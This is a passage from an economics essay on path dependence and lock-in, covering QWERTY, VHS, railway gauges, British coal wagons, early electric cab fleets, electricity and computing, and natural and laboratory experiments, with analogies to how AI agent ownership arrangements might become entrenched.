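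Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Strong's group of ten typists was also small. But the Navy's ten-day payback still looks wrong, because two later tests, neither with a comparison group, gave retraining times similar to Strong's. After 104 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before. Typists at Oregon State University had recovered up to 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours.

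All these retraining trials tested people who already knew QWERTY. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so the relevant comparison for them is the speed each layout eventually allows. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, lists the three estimates that Liebowitz and Margolis took from ergonomic research, which put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Donald Norman, an ergonomics specialist whom Puffert consulted, estimates that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

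Liebowitz and Margolis consider the smaller figures too small to be a clear advantage. Kay replies that competition is supposed to reward small advantages, so a product that is 5% faster should normally win unless something prevents it.

Both sides could be right. A typist who became 5% faster and typed for eight hours a day would save about 23 minutes a day. Recovering 100 hours of retraining would take about 260 such days, and somebody who typed for two hours a day would need more than four years. A beginner would get the same 5% without retraining, if offices had the right machines. So almost everyone who already types could be right not to switch, even if the original choice left all of them slightly worse off.

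### Why so few people switch now

Computers have made changing a keyboard's layout almost free, apart from the retraining, yet few people use Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as further evidence that Dvorak has little to offer.

Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) gives another reason people don't switch. It describes a man who thought about carrying a Dvorak keyboard around but gave up because he would have to install drivers on every Windows machine he used. Most discussions of switching count only the effort of learning the new layout and leave out small, recurring inconveniences like this one. People who use only their own laptop hardly face this problem, but most of them haven't switched either.

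The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey has asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists, which could change every machine in the building, wouldn't convert if a better keyboard existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considers this test circular because it assumes that a market failure would give some company a profitable way to correct it, then treats the absence of a correction as evidence that nothing failed. He also objects that the critics demand that he prove the losses are large but don't prove that they are small.

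McCloskey's insurer has practical reasons to stay with QWERTY whether Dvorak is 5% better or no better at all. To switch, it would have to retrain each typist for about 100 hours. Some of them would leave before the investment paid off, and their replacements would arrive knowing QWERTY.

### Accident or design

It is a myth that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down. Many early users were telegraph operators, who had to type as fast as the Morse code came in, and Yasuoka and Yasuoka think their needs shaped the layout. In American Morse, for example, the signal for Z was easy to confuse with the letters SE, so an operator would want S close to both Z and E. Later changes were compromises between the inventors and the manufacturer. In 1882, Remington's sellers moved M and swapped C with X to get around existing patents. Yasuoka and Yasuoka see no consistent plan in how the layout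 developed.

Kay thinks Sholes planned the layout so that letters on neighbouring typebars would rarely occur together in English. Some letters had to be neighbours, because 26 of the 44 typebars in the basket carried letters. Galbraith and Kay report a test of this using a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain. Letters on neighbouring typebars followed each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

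Kay's theory is compatible with an apparent counterexample from Yasuoka and Yasuoka, that E and R, one of the most common letter pairs in English, were only 16 degrees apart in the basket. On a circle of 44 bars, 16 degrees is two places, which leaves one bar between them. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, tried this on an 1896 Remington and confirmed that one bar in between was enough to deal with the jamming.

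QWERTY was probably a very good layout for the first typewriters, whether or not Sholes followed a rule. In 2011 Kay thought this supported David and Arthur, because a temporary mechanical problem had shaped a permanent standard. But by 2025 he and Galbraith denied that QWERTY was a case of path dependence, arguing that it has survived on merit, partly because people type faster when their hands alternate. QWERTY alternates hands on six of the ten most common letter pairs in English and four of the five most common three-letter sequences.

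Fifteen letter combinations are thin evidence, and Galbraith and Kay also cite a model of finger movement that gives Dvorak a slight edge. Kay's earlier conclusion is more convincing. He and Galbraith estimate that Sholes's solution to jamming was useful for about 25 years, and the layout has lasted more than a century since. David's test for path dependence requires only that several outcomes could have lasted, and that people chose one for reasons unrelated to what would matter later. QWERTY seems to pass even if it is as good as any other layout.

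Kay's work on other languages offers a better example of an inferior layout spreading. The French, German and Italian versions of QWERTY each moved a few letters, and Kay found that these changes reduced the risk of jamming in those languages. Spanish typists, however, got the English layout. In one Spanish novel, the letter pairs that Kay tested would have used neighbouring typebars 1,330 times on QWERTY and never on the French layout. He suggests that the Spanish-speaking market seemed too small to justify a special version, and that American exporters dominated it. QWERTY's spread to Spanish therefore seems to owe more to its being the exporters' home standard than to its quality, although Liebowitz and Margolis had treated its worldwide spread as a sign of quality.

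### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS video recorders used incompatible cassettes and competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Betamax came out first but lost, so being first was not enough. Puffert reviews the dispute over why VHS won.

Arthur attributed the outcome to film rental. Shops stocked more films for the system with more users, and new buyers chose the system with more films. He suggested tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

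In 1992 Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that this loop was real and that it explained why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping it on sale as a minority system. But the rental market developed only after VHS had a strong lead, so it can't explain how VHS got ahead.

Cusumano and colleagues attribute VHS's early lead to three business decisions. JVC shared VHS with several major competitors, while Sony went ahead without major partners. The VHS group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity. JVC also chose a longer playing time, while Sony chose a more compact cassette, and for several years a Betamax cassette couldn't hold a whole American football game. Manufacturers and distributors then moved to VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected one system to win.

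Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win over Betamax mainly to its longer playing time. They argue that VHS was closer to what customers wanted, so path dependence is not needed to explain the outcome. They also presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for home users, and Puffert accepts that they refuted the claim that an inferior product had won.

Puffert and Liebowitz still disagree about whether VHS's advantage in playing time was temporary. Puffert thinks it was. If so, a passing weakness in Sony's early cassettes may have influenced the market long afterwards. Liebowitz answered in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette had a permanent advantage, because at any given playing time its tape could run faster and produce a better picture. If he is right, VHS might have won without any bandwagon effect.

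Large firms in Katz and Shapiro's work may prefer incompatibility, but JVC started behind and built a large network by sharing its system with rivals. A company that enters the market for AI agents late might have the same incentive to share its system, at least with companies that agree to adopt it.

VHS's dominance ended when DVDs replaced tape in the 2000s. Nobody had to convert the old recorders, and households could keep using them for as long as they had tapes to watch.

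### Railway gauge

The width of railway track is the clearest case of a standard that persisted. Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches spread because he used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that railway gauges might have developed very differently if they had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience at almost any other mine.

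Many engineers today would choose a broader railway gauge if they were starting again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting existing track.

Expert opinion has also changed direction more than once. From the late 1830s locomotive builders wanted broader track to make room for more powerful engines, and railways in several parts of the world adopted it. Improvements in locomotive design soon removed much of this advantage. By the 1860s many engineers wanted narrow track instead, because it could follow sharper curves through mountains and needed fewer bridges and tunnels. A government that had imposed a gauge based on the best advice available in 1840 would have received nearly the opposite advice a generation later. This supports David's preference for keeping options open over Arthur's advice to back a clear favourite early.

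Having several gauges did more damage than having a slightly narrow one. A new line nearly always copied the gauge of the line it joined, so early local choices spread across whole regions and caused problems where regions with different gauges met. Most early builders were thinking about local traffic and didn't foresee how important long-distance traffic would become. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use.

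North American companies adopted a common gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, and railways across the southern United States changed their gauge together in 1886. Puffert attributes this to the formation of large railway systems that crossed regional boundaries and to cooperation between independent companies. This is roughly what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

Other places took much longer. Britain's Great Western Railway kept a different gauge for more than half a century, until 1892. Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each. Spain's gauge has become more of a burden as its economy has integrated with the rest of Europe, but Spain hasn't changed it because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

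Puffert argues that costly differences survived where a region with an unusual gauge had grown large before anyone saw the value of converting. Suppose that a break between two gauges wastes £1 million a year and that converting track costs £20,000 a mile. Converting 100 miles would then pay for itself in two years, and converting 10,000 miles would pay for itself in 200 years.

Even the successful conversions ended with one of the earliest gauges as the standard. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where railway gauge is independent of early railway history. He attributes the inefficiency to limited foresight rather than market failure, which would make it second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification.

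The history of railway gauges suggests that, for AI agents, several incompatible systems could be a worse legacy than one mediocre standard. It also suggests that connecting such systems is cheapest while they are small, which is when companies have the least reason to care about it.

### Britain's small coal wagons

British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen complained about these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. He thought Britain couldn't easily replace them because it had built its terminals, tracks and sidings to suit them. David later cited the wagons as a parallel to QWERTY.

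Divided ownership made the problem worse, because the railways ran the trains but collieries and others owned many of the wagons. As Puffert recounts, this arrangement had suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, and regulators had given wagon owners rights to protect them from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century those rights had become an obstacle, because a railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners a lot of compensation. It also couldn't improve matters gradually, because most of the savings would come only after a large proportion of the old wagons had gone.

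The historian Van Vleck defended the small wagons in the 1990s. She argued that they let customers order small amounts of coal as needed, and that bigger wagons would have meant more road deliveries, which were expensive. Scott replied that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and that the wagons had outdated brakes and were generally in poor condition. He calculated that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have reduced railway operating costs by about 56%. The return to society would have been about 24%, but the railways would have received too little of it to profit from the investment.

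Van Vleck and Scott disagree partly because they made different assumptions about what could change. Van Vleck's estimates of the possible savings were smaller largely because she assumed that ownership and regulation would stay as they were, while Scott let both change. The small wagons look tolerable if split ownership was unavoidable, but very wasteful if it could have been changed. The same choice of assumptions will affect any estimate of the losses from an early deployment architecture, since the architecture is itself largely an arrangement of ownership and control.

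The government nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War, and the small wagons soon disappeared. To Puffert, the case appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for a true market failure, but he isn't certain because Scott didn't estimate the cost of changing the institutions earlier. The case does support David's point about remedies that need public authority.

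The coal wagon case is the closest of the four to the choice between personally owned and centrally coordinated agents. Scattered ownership blocked an improvement that depended on nearly everyone changing, and single ownership removed the obstacle. But the wagon owners' rights were meant to protect them from a more powerful business that they depended on. People who own their agents might want similar protection, and a calculation of operating costs would not include its value.

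### How the cases compare

Economists often cite keyboards and railways because those standards lasted so long. David himself regards them as useful illustrations rather than typical cases, since most arrangements face disruption sooner. These cases show that an early choice sometimes persists for a century or more, but not how often this happens.

| | How long did it last? | Was it inferior? | Was it reversible? | How far do historians agree? |
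|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Since the 1870s, and still in use | Perhaps slightly, for skilled typists | Yes, but retraining takes about 100 hours | They agree that it persisted, but not on why it won or whether a better layout lost |
| VHS | About three decades | Probably not, for home users | A new technology replaced it | Few still defend Betamax as better; the cause of VHS's early lead is in dispute |
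| Stephenson's gauge | Almost 200 years, and still in use | Somewhat narrow, in many engineers' view | Only at a cost greater than the gain | Its persistence is clear; the size of the loss is uncertain |
| Several gauges side by side | From a few decades to more than a century | Yes, wherever traffic had to cross between them | Yes, where companies cooperated or the region was small | The extra cost is clear; Puffert blames poor foresight, not market failure |
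| Small coal wagons | Until after the Second World War | Yes according to Scott; Van Vleck defended them | Yes, once ownership changed | They disagree about the size of the loss and whether an earlier change would have been worth its cost |

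## When ownership itself was the question: cars, electricity and computing

The rights of British wagon owners helped keep small coal wagons in use long after better ones were available. Ownership mattered even more in the early history of cars, electricity and computing, when people had to choose between owning a machine and paying someone else to run it. A New Yorker in 1900 could buy a car or hire one from a company's fleet. A factory could generate its own electricity or buy it from a power station, and an office in 1985 could share the company's mainframe or buy its own computers. The choice between personally owned and fleet-operated agents is more like these choices than like the choice of a keyboard layout.

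### The electric cab fleets

Henry Morris and Pedro Salom, two inventors from Philadelphia, began running about a dozen electric cabs in New York in March 1897. They leased the vehicles by the month or by the ride instead of selling them, according to Klein's *The forgotten history of New York's first electric taxi fleet*. The business soon became the Electric Vehicle Company, and William Whitney, a financier who had electrified the city's streetcars, took it over. In *Visions of Transportation* (2002), Kirsch and Mom explain that the company's owners wanted to offer one all-electric transport service for the whole city, with cabs on the roads and streetcars on the rails.

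A fleet could get around the main weakness of electric cars by swapping batteries. Each cab carried a 1,250-pound battery with a range of up to 25 miles. When the cab returned to its station, an overhead crane replaced the used battery with a charged one in about three minutes. A private owner had to wait many hours for a battery to charge. *The New Station of the New York Electric Vehicle Transportation Company*, a 1901 trade-journal article by Fliess, describes a building with charging racks for 640 batteries and room for 540 vehicles. The company had only 300 vehicles at the time, and hoped to have them all working within two months if it could find enough competent drivers.

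The Electric Vehicle Company had planned to run 12,000 cabs. The historian John Rae thought it put about 2,000 into service, according to Rhodes (2014) in *Car Wars*. Kirsch and Mom estimate that it had about 850 at the start of 1901. Their figure is more convincing because they add it up city by city: a combined 650 in New York, Boston and Washington, 109 in Chicago and perhaps 90 elsewhere.

The equipment wore out too fast. Batteries had such short lives before 1902 that lasting profits were unlikely, and one manufacturer remembered tyres that lasted only two or three hundred miles. The first cabs each covered about 4,500 miles a year, so a cab with tyres like those would have needed at least fifteen sets a year. The company also ran its operations outside New York badly, and in 1899 the *New York Herald* revealed that the company had obtained a loan by fraud. The company defaulted in 1907.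 An affiliated company kept electric cabs going in New York until 1912, despite a drivers' strike in 1906 and a fire the next year that destroyed much of the fleet.

Kirsch and Mom argue that the company lost both to petrol and to the idea that people should own and drive their own vehicles rather than use transport as a service. For decades, most historians had thought its only mistake was backing the wrong technology.

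Petrol was already ahead of electricity among vehicles for individual use in 1900. Electric vehicles led in that year's census, by 1,575 to 936, only because the total included cabs. Without the company's 850 or so cabs, about 725 electric vehicles remain.

Cab fleets outlived the electric cab. In 1907 a New York businessman, Harry Allen, started a service with 65 petrol cabs imported from France, and he had 700 within a year. But a trade journal that Kirsch and Mom cite reported that average takings per cab fell by half as the novelty wore off and more cabs appeared. Taxis survived as a small part of city transport, while most American households eventually bought a car.

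### Would an earlier grid have changed the outcome?

Private owners of electric cars needed somewhere to charge them, and few places outside cities had a good electricity supply. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) studied how much this mattered by relating manufacturers' choice of engine to local conditions. Their data covered more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942, with locations as precise as the municipality.

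*The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, an article in Scientific American, summarises the results. Electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. Poor access to electricity confined electric car makers to urban areas. By the 1910s the industry had settled on petrol, and it stayed with petrol as the grid expanded over the following decades.

Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated an America in which the grid spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. This was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. If the grid had come 20 years earlier, electric cars might have taken 68% to 79% of the market, according to Bakker (2021) in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible result is a dual system, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.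 Kirsch had already suggested something similar in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*.

The simulation is good evidence that infrastructure mattered, but its exact percentages are less reliable. Towns with a good electricity supply probably also had better streets and shorter journeys, which suited electric cars anyway, and a model can't easily separate these influences completely. Taalbi also acknowledges, in ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures*, that electric cars had other problems, such as low speed.

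The study explains the choice of engine better than the choice between owning and hiring. The cab company had its own charging station, so the lack of a grid hurt it less than it hurt private owners. An earlier grid would have helped people own electric cars but might have done little for the fleets.

Petrol let private car owners tour the countryside without relying on an operator's depot, because shops across the country already sold it alongside kerosene for lamps. No cab company could offer that independence. A personally owned agent would similarly need shops, banks and employers to accept it wherever its owner wants to use it.

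### Fleets return as robotaxis

Private cars have dominated American travel for nearly a century, and 92% of households have a vehicle. Self-driving cars, or robotaxis, have now brought back fleets. Waymo, the American market leader, deploys its cars only in fleets. It provided over 400,000 trips a week in early 2026, according to Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis*.

Automation could remove the cost of the driver, which is most of the price of an Uber ride. It also favours large companies. A robotaxi company spends billions of dollars developing its software, but can then use it in many cities. It also benefits from a network effect, since having more customers shortens the empty journeys between passengers. Like the electric cab company, a robotaxi company handles expensive support for its customers, which now includes depots, maps and remote staff who help when a car gets stuck.

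None of this guarantees that fleets will win. The same software could drive a private car, and several carmakers want to sell it for that use. General Motors closed its robotaxi service and moved the work to features for the cars it sells. Tesla has suggested that people could buy self-driving cars and hire them out through its network.

Law professors Smith and Wansley want regulators to act before one company dominates. They think a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than tens of millions of motorists, but that this political opportunity may end once robotaxis become popular. They would let any company enter the market with as many cars as it likes, subject to safety rules. Riders could cancel a subscription at any time and get a refund for any unused part. Otherwise, a newcomer that served only half of a city would struggle to attract people who had already paid a rival for all their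 travel. Regulators might also require dominant companies to offer rides through other companies' apps.

Another proposal would protect people who have given up their cars. A pricing algorithm could identify them because they keep accepting rides when fares go up, and then charge them more. Smith and Wansley would ban companies from using a rider's past choices to set fares, so that everybody making the same trip under the same conditions would pay the same price. This idea is useful for agents too, because someone who has relied on an agent for years may have no other convenient way to manage their affairs, and the company running it will probably know.

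Fleets are particularly weak in emergencies. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Smith and Wansley want companies to keep enough cars available for an evacuation and to let emergency officials direct them, which would turn competing fleets into one centrally coordinated system for a few days.

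Most of these measures would protect people from lock-in to one company but would do much less to prevent lock-in to fleets in general. Smith and Wansley hope that robotaxis will free parking spaces for homes, parks and cycle lanes. If a city builds homes on its car parks, residents could still switch from Waymo to a competitor, but returning to private cars would be much harder.

They also suggest that personal AI agents might find and negotiate rides, which would weaken the big platforms' hold on customers. This would work only if the platforms agreed to deal with those agents or regulators required them to.

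### From private generators to the power station

Electricity moved in the opposite direction, from private ownership to central supply. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but many factories, hotels and department stores installed their own generators. In 1902, factories, street railways and other businesses still generated more than half of America's electricity for themselves. By 1920, about four decades after Edison's station opened, utilities were generating roughly 70% of it.

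Large power stations had two main advantages. Steam turbines produced electricity more cheaply at a large scale, and customers who needed power at different times could share the same capacity. Suppose a factory uses 100 kilowatts during the day and a theatre uses 100 kilowatts in the evening. If each has its own generator, they need 200 kilowatts of capacity, and half of it is always idle. A shared station can serve both with 100 kilowatts.

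But a large station had to reach customers who used incompatible equipment. Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows in one direction. At the low voltage customers used, it could not travel much more than a mile economically. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, could travel much farther because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end. By the time this became practical, city centres were full of direct-current equipment, including streetcars.

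The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, came into commercial use in the 1890s and connected the two systems. A utility could build a large alternating-current station at a distance and install converters where the old network began, so customers could keep their motors. In 1988, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn used the converter as their main example of a gateway and argued that it helped end the contest between the two currents by making a gradual change possible. According to Kirsch and Mom, David later argued that Edison's wish for a graceful exit mattered as much as the technical merits of the two systems.

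Conversion protected customers' equipment for so long that Consolidated Edison, New York's utility, did not cut off its last direct-current customer in Manhattan until 2007. But the rotary converter also let a large station supply lamps, motors and streetcars alike, so it could take business from small generating plants of every kind. Interoperability helped to concentrate control in this case, though people often expect it to spread control more widely. Gateways between agents could have the same effect if one company's system is much cheaper to run than the others.

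Central supply also survived a financial disaster. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the remaining utility combinations. Yet customers didn't return to private generators on any large scale. They bought power from regional monopolies at regulated prices, and the generating plants lasted for 40 or 50 years. A 1978 law required American utilities to buy power from some small producers, and many households now have solar panels, but most of those still depend on the grid.

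Factories that bought electricity from a utility gave up generating their own power but gained more control over how they used it. A steam engine had driven the whole factory through belts, whereas separate electric motors let the owner rearrange the machines. The utility charged by the kilowatt-hour and had little idea which customers used the power most profitably. Kshirsagar argues that companies selling AI services are in a much stronger position, because they can see which uses succeed and then compete with their own customers. If an AI company is to supply the computing while the customer controls the work, as with electricity, the customer's data would therefore need some protection.

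### Computing changed direction twice

Computers in the 1960s were so expensive that most organisations had to share them. Time-sharing, which MIT demonstrated in 1961, let many people use one machine from separate terminals by switching rapidly between their tasks. That year the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day become a public utility, like the telephone system.

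The microprocessor, which fits a computer's central processor on one chip, made personal ownership of computers possible. Intel began selling one in 1971, hobbyists could buy a computer kit by 1975, and IBM introduced its PC in 1981. Spreadsheets gave office workers a reason to want a PC. A department could buy a few without asking anyone to shut down the mainframe, and a PC with the right add-on could also act as a mainframe terminal. PCs were common in offices by about 1990, less than twenty years after Intel's first microprocessor.

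Faster networks then made shared machines attractive again. Telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and several went bankrupt soon afterwards. The cable stayed in the ground, and Kshirsagar credits it with making cloud computing and much of the internet economy possible. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Within about a decade, large companies such as Netflix were relying on rented machines.

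Neither change was complete. Many banks still have mainframes, and people who keep their photographs on a company's servers usually own the phone that took them. Computing split into layers with different owners, so a person might own the device, rent the software and leave the data with another company. Agents could divide the same way, with users renting the model but keeping the memory it works from.

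Kshirsagar thinks AI services could give their owners more power than cloud hosting did. Netflix ran its own code on Amazon's servers, and Amazon supplied only the machines. With an AI service, much of the reasoning takes place inside the provider's model. Kshirsagar also estimates that AI chips remain useful for only one to three years, so a crash would not leave cheap equipment for newcomers as the telecoms crash did.

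But short-lived chips could also weaken lock-in, because a company that has to replace its chips every few years has regular chances to change its arrangements, unlike the owner of a 40-year power plant. A person who wants to own an agent may not need the newest chips, either. Kshirsagar sees models that anyone can download as the main hope for spreading the benefits of AI, and notes that better software could greatly reduce the hardware these models need.

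### Do ownership patterns last as long as technical standards?

| | Main ownership pattern | Technical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Private ownership, for about a century; fleets are now returning | Petrol engines, for more than a century; electric cars are now returning |
| Electricity | Utilities, for about a century | Alternating current, since the 1890s |
| Computing | Shared until about 1980, then personal, with a return to shared machines from 2006 | The instruction set of a 1978 Intel processor, whose descendants run many PCs and cloud servers |

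Only computing clearly supports the idea that ownership patterns are less durable than technical standards. Intel's instruction set, the basic commands its processors execute, survived the move from personal machines to rented ones. With cars and electricity, the ownership pattern lasted about as long as the technology.

Computing probably changed faster because one person or department could buy a PC and benefit from it immediately, whatever others did. The machines also wore out or became obsolete within a few years. Private cars and central power stations had roads, filling stations, car parks and power lines built around them, and these lasted much longer than cars or light bulbs. A household could buy a generator or sell its car, but it couldn't replace this infrastructure on its own.

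Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because ownership was once in doubt, so the sample leaves out industries where nobody challenged the original pattern. All three histories are mainly American. The durations depend on what counts as a change of ownership, since old and new arrangements overlapped for decades. For most of their history, none of these machines built up a detailed memory of the person using them. Such a memory could make an agent harder to replace than a PC.

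Today's agents are more like computing than like cars or electricity. Users can try a second agent without giving up the first, and operators often replace models and chips. Agents would become more like cars if shops, workplaces and public services reorganized around one arrangement, for example by closing the websites and counters that people can use without a company's agent.

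## Statistical and laboratory tests of path dependence

Historians can argue about QWERTY indefinitely because they can't rerun history from 1873 with a different Remington keyboard. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because hardly anyone studies the early choices that people soon dropped. Galbraith and Kay add that true path dependence is hard to identify because many things that seem stuck are only changing slowly.

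A proper test of path dependence needs a comparison. Economists have looked for cases where a war, a border or a new kind of transport changed conditions in some towns more than in others. Other researchers have set up small markets and run them many times.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

Early American traders moved goods by river until they reached falls or rapids, where they had to unload and carry everything overland, which they called portage. On the James River in Virginia, tobacco growers sent their crop downstream in small boats to the falls, which ocean-going ships couldn't pass. Merchants gathered there, financial services followed, and the place became Richmond. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop at the falls, but Richmond stayed where it was.

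Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied 53 river basins that cross the "fall line", where rivers drop from higher ground onto the coastal plain of the eastern and southern United States. They compared areas within 15 miles of each crossing with other areas in the same basin. The old portage areas are about 1.7 times as bright at night, and their population density is 2.5 to 3 times as high. (Bleakley and Lin describe these gaps as 50% to 110%, but they are reading differences in logarithms as percentages, which understates large gaps.)

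To test whether portage towns have some other advantage that still matters, Bleakley and Lin looked at sites farther inland on the same rivers and found no significant concentration of people there. They also found that portage towns are bigger where the river drains more land upstream, which would have meant more farmers with goods to trade. A portage site with 10% more land upstream is about 4% more densely populated today. The Mississippi drains a vast area but is too big to form rapids at the fall line, and it has no city there.

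The towns didn't decline as portage disappeared. In 1880 the average fall-line county had 13.1% of the water-transport jobs on its river, and by 1930 only 2.6%. Yet the density of portage counties relative to comparable counties was almost 60% higher in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870.

Bleakley and Lin found little sign that old buildings kept people at portage sites. Only a small share of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that share is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere. They can't rule out that some other durable asset kept people there, but they favor the explanation that people and businesses want to be near each other, and that the old trading post determined which of many similar places they settled in.

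A town's location, like a railway gauge, can outlast nearly everything built to suit it. Regularly replacing chips and models may therefore do less to prevent lock-in of AI agent architectures than it seems to.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) reached a very different conclusion using evidence from Japan. American bombers destroyed large parts of many Japanese cities, mostly in the last five months of the Second World War. Luck partly determined which cities suffered. For example, the crew that bombed Nagasaki had meant to bomb Kokura but couldn't see it through the clouds.

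Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 cities during and after the war. If the damage had been permanent, a city's wartime losses would be unrelated to its later growth, and the coefficient linking the two would be 0. If cities had recovered completely, the coefficient would be −1, because a city that fell 10% behind the others would later gain 10% on them. The estimate was −1.05 for growth up to 1960, so the typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years.

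The Americans might have bombed fast-growing cities more heavily, and such cities would have recovered anyway. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for prewar growth, the estimate for 1960 shrank to −0.76, meaning that cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss. By 1965 it had reached −1.03, which indicates a full recovery. Government money for rebuilding had only a small effect.

In most bombed cities only about 1% of the people died, so much of the recovery could have been refugees going home. Hiroshima also returned to its prewar growth trend, though more slowly than other cities. Returning refugees can't explain that recovery, because the atomic bomb immediately killed more than 20% of the city's population.

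Davis and Weinstein conclude that lasting features of a place, such as a coast or a plain, largely determine where people settle, and that increasing returns mainly affect how concentrated the population becomes.

But lock-in could also explain a quick recovery. Surviving roads, property rights and planning rules may have brought people back to the same sites. People could also expect Osaka to become a major city again, which gave them a good reason to return. The bombing therefore shows that an established pattern may survive even an extremely violent shock if the shock is brief, but it doesn't show whether geography or history held the pattern in place.

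### The airport hub that didn't go home

Germany provides a better test, because its shock lasted over 40 years and then largely went away. In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe and 30.8% of Germany's air passengers, while Frankfurt had 9.5%. After the war, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany. By 1988 it had 8.4% of West German passengers, and Frankfurt had 36.5%.

Germany reunified in 1990 and soon voted to move its parliament back to Berlin. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, found no matching return of air traffic. Berlin's share of that traffic was still falling slightly when their data ended in 2002.

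To check that a country's largest airport wasn't changing for other reasons, Redding and colleagues looked at 15 other western European countries. In all 15, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002 and served the largest city, while neither was true in Germany.

Frankfurt's location doesn't explain its lead either. The average distance to the destinations in the study is 3,818 kilometres from Frankfurt and 3,838 from Berlin. Frankfurt's lead comes from passengers changing planes, who go there because it has so many other flights.

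Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne had similar shares of passengers, so any of them might have replaced Berlin. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt most likely succeeded because the American military chose it as its European air transport terminal in 1948. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway. The military's decision closely resembles the small historical events in Arthur's model.

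The study covers only one hub, and it doesn't show that Frankfurt is a bad place for one. Redding and colleagues estimate that moving the hub to another German city would change its profits by far less than a new hub would cost to build. Similarly, a site 30 miles from a portage town might have served just as well. Both studies are good evidence that history alone can keep something in place, but neither shows that people lost much as a result. Both results are therefore compatible with Liebowitz and Margolis's view of market failure.

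The contrast with Japan suggests that the length of a disruption matters more than its violence. The bombing ended before people had much reason to build their lives around other cities, whereas airlines and passengers had four decades to build around Frankfurt. If this carries over to AI agents, a dominant company could survive a disastrous week-long outage, but personally owned agents might not return after a ten-year government ban ended.

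### Groups of four in the laboratory

None of these natural experiments shows whether a better option lost. In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide in advance which option is better. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) put people in groups of four, with two people of each type, much like two buyers and two sellers. Each group played 15 rounds. Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, and in the rest each person chose between two platforms without talking to the others.

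In one version, each person earned 9 points a round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone alone on a platform earned 1. So a group that began on the worse platform would gain by moving together, but anyone who moved alone would drop from 7 points to 1.

None of the 60 markets Hossain and Morgan ran got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it was the only one available at the start. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) concluded that the theory "probably should be laid to rest", except perhaps for languages, where switching is difficult.

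Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment lacked increasing returns in David's sense. The experiment's rules partly support this objection. People gained from meeting the other type but lost when a second person of their own type joined them, as a seller loses from a competitor. After four people had joined, nobody was left to attract. People could also switch platforms in every round at no extra cost, and unlike typists, they had nothing to relearn.

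### When coordination breaks down

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students at a Norwegian business school, using the original software and instructions. With the original payoffs, they got almost the same result. Then they changed one number in each version. In the version described above, they raised the payoff for being the only seller on the worse platform when both buyers are there from 8 points to 19.

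This change gave nobody a good reason to abandon the better platform once all four were on it, because a person who left alone would still earn only 1. Yet coordination collapsed. The following averages, calculated from Heggedal and Helland's results, give the share of choices that went to the better platform in the last set of markets, after the opening monopoly:

| | Better platform opened first | Worse platform opened first |
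|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 99% | 93% |
| One payoff raised | 51% | 24% |

Giving the worse platform a head start made little difference in the original game but halved the better platform's share in the altered one. Each figure comes from only four or five groups, although a statistical analysis of all the sessions also found that an inferior first platform made good choices less likely.

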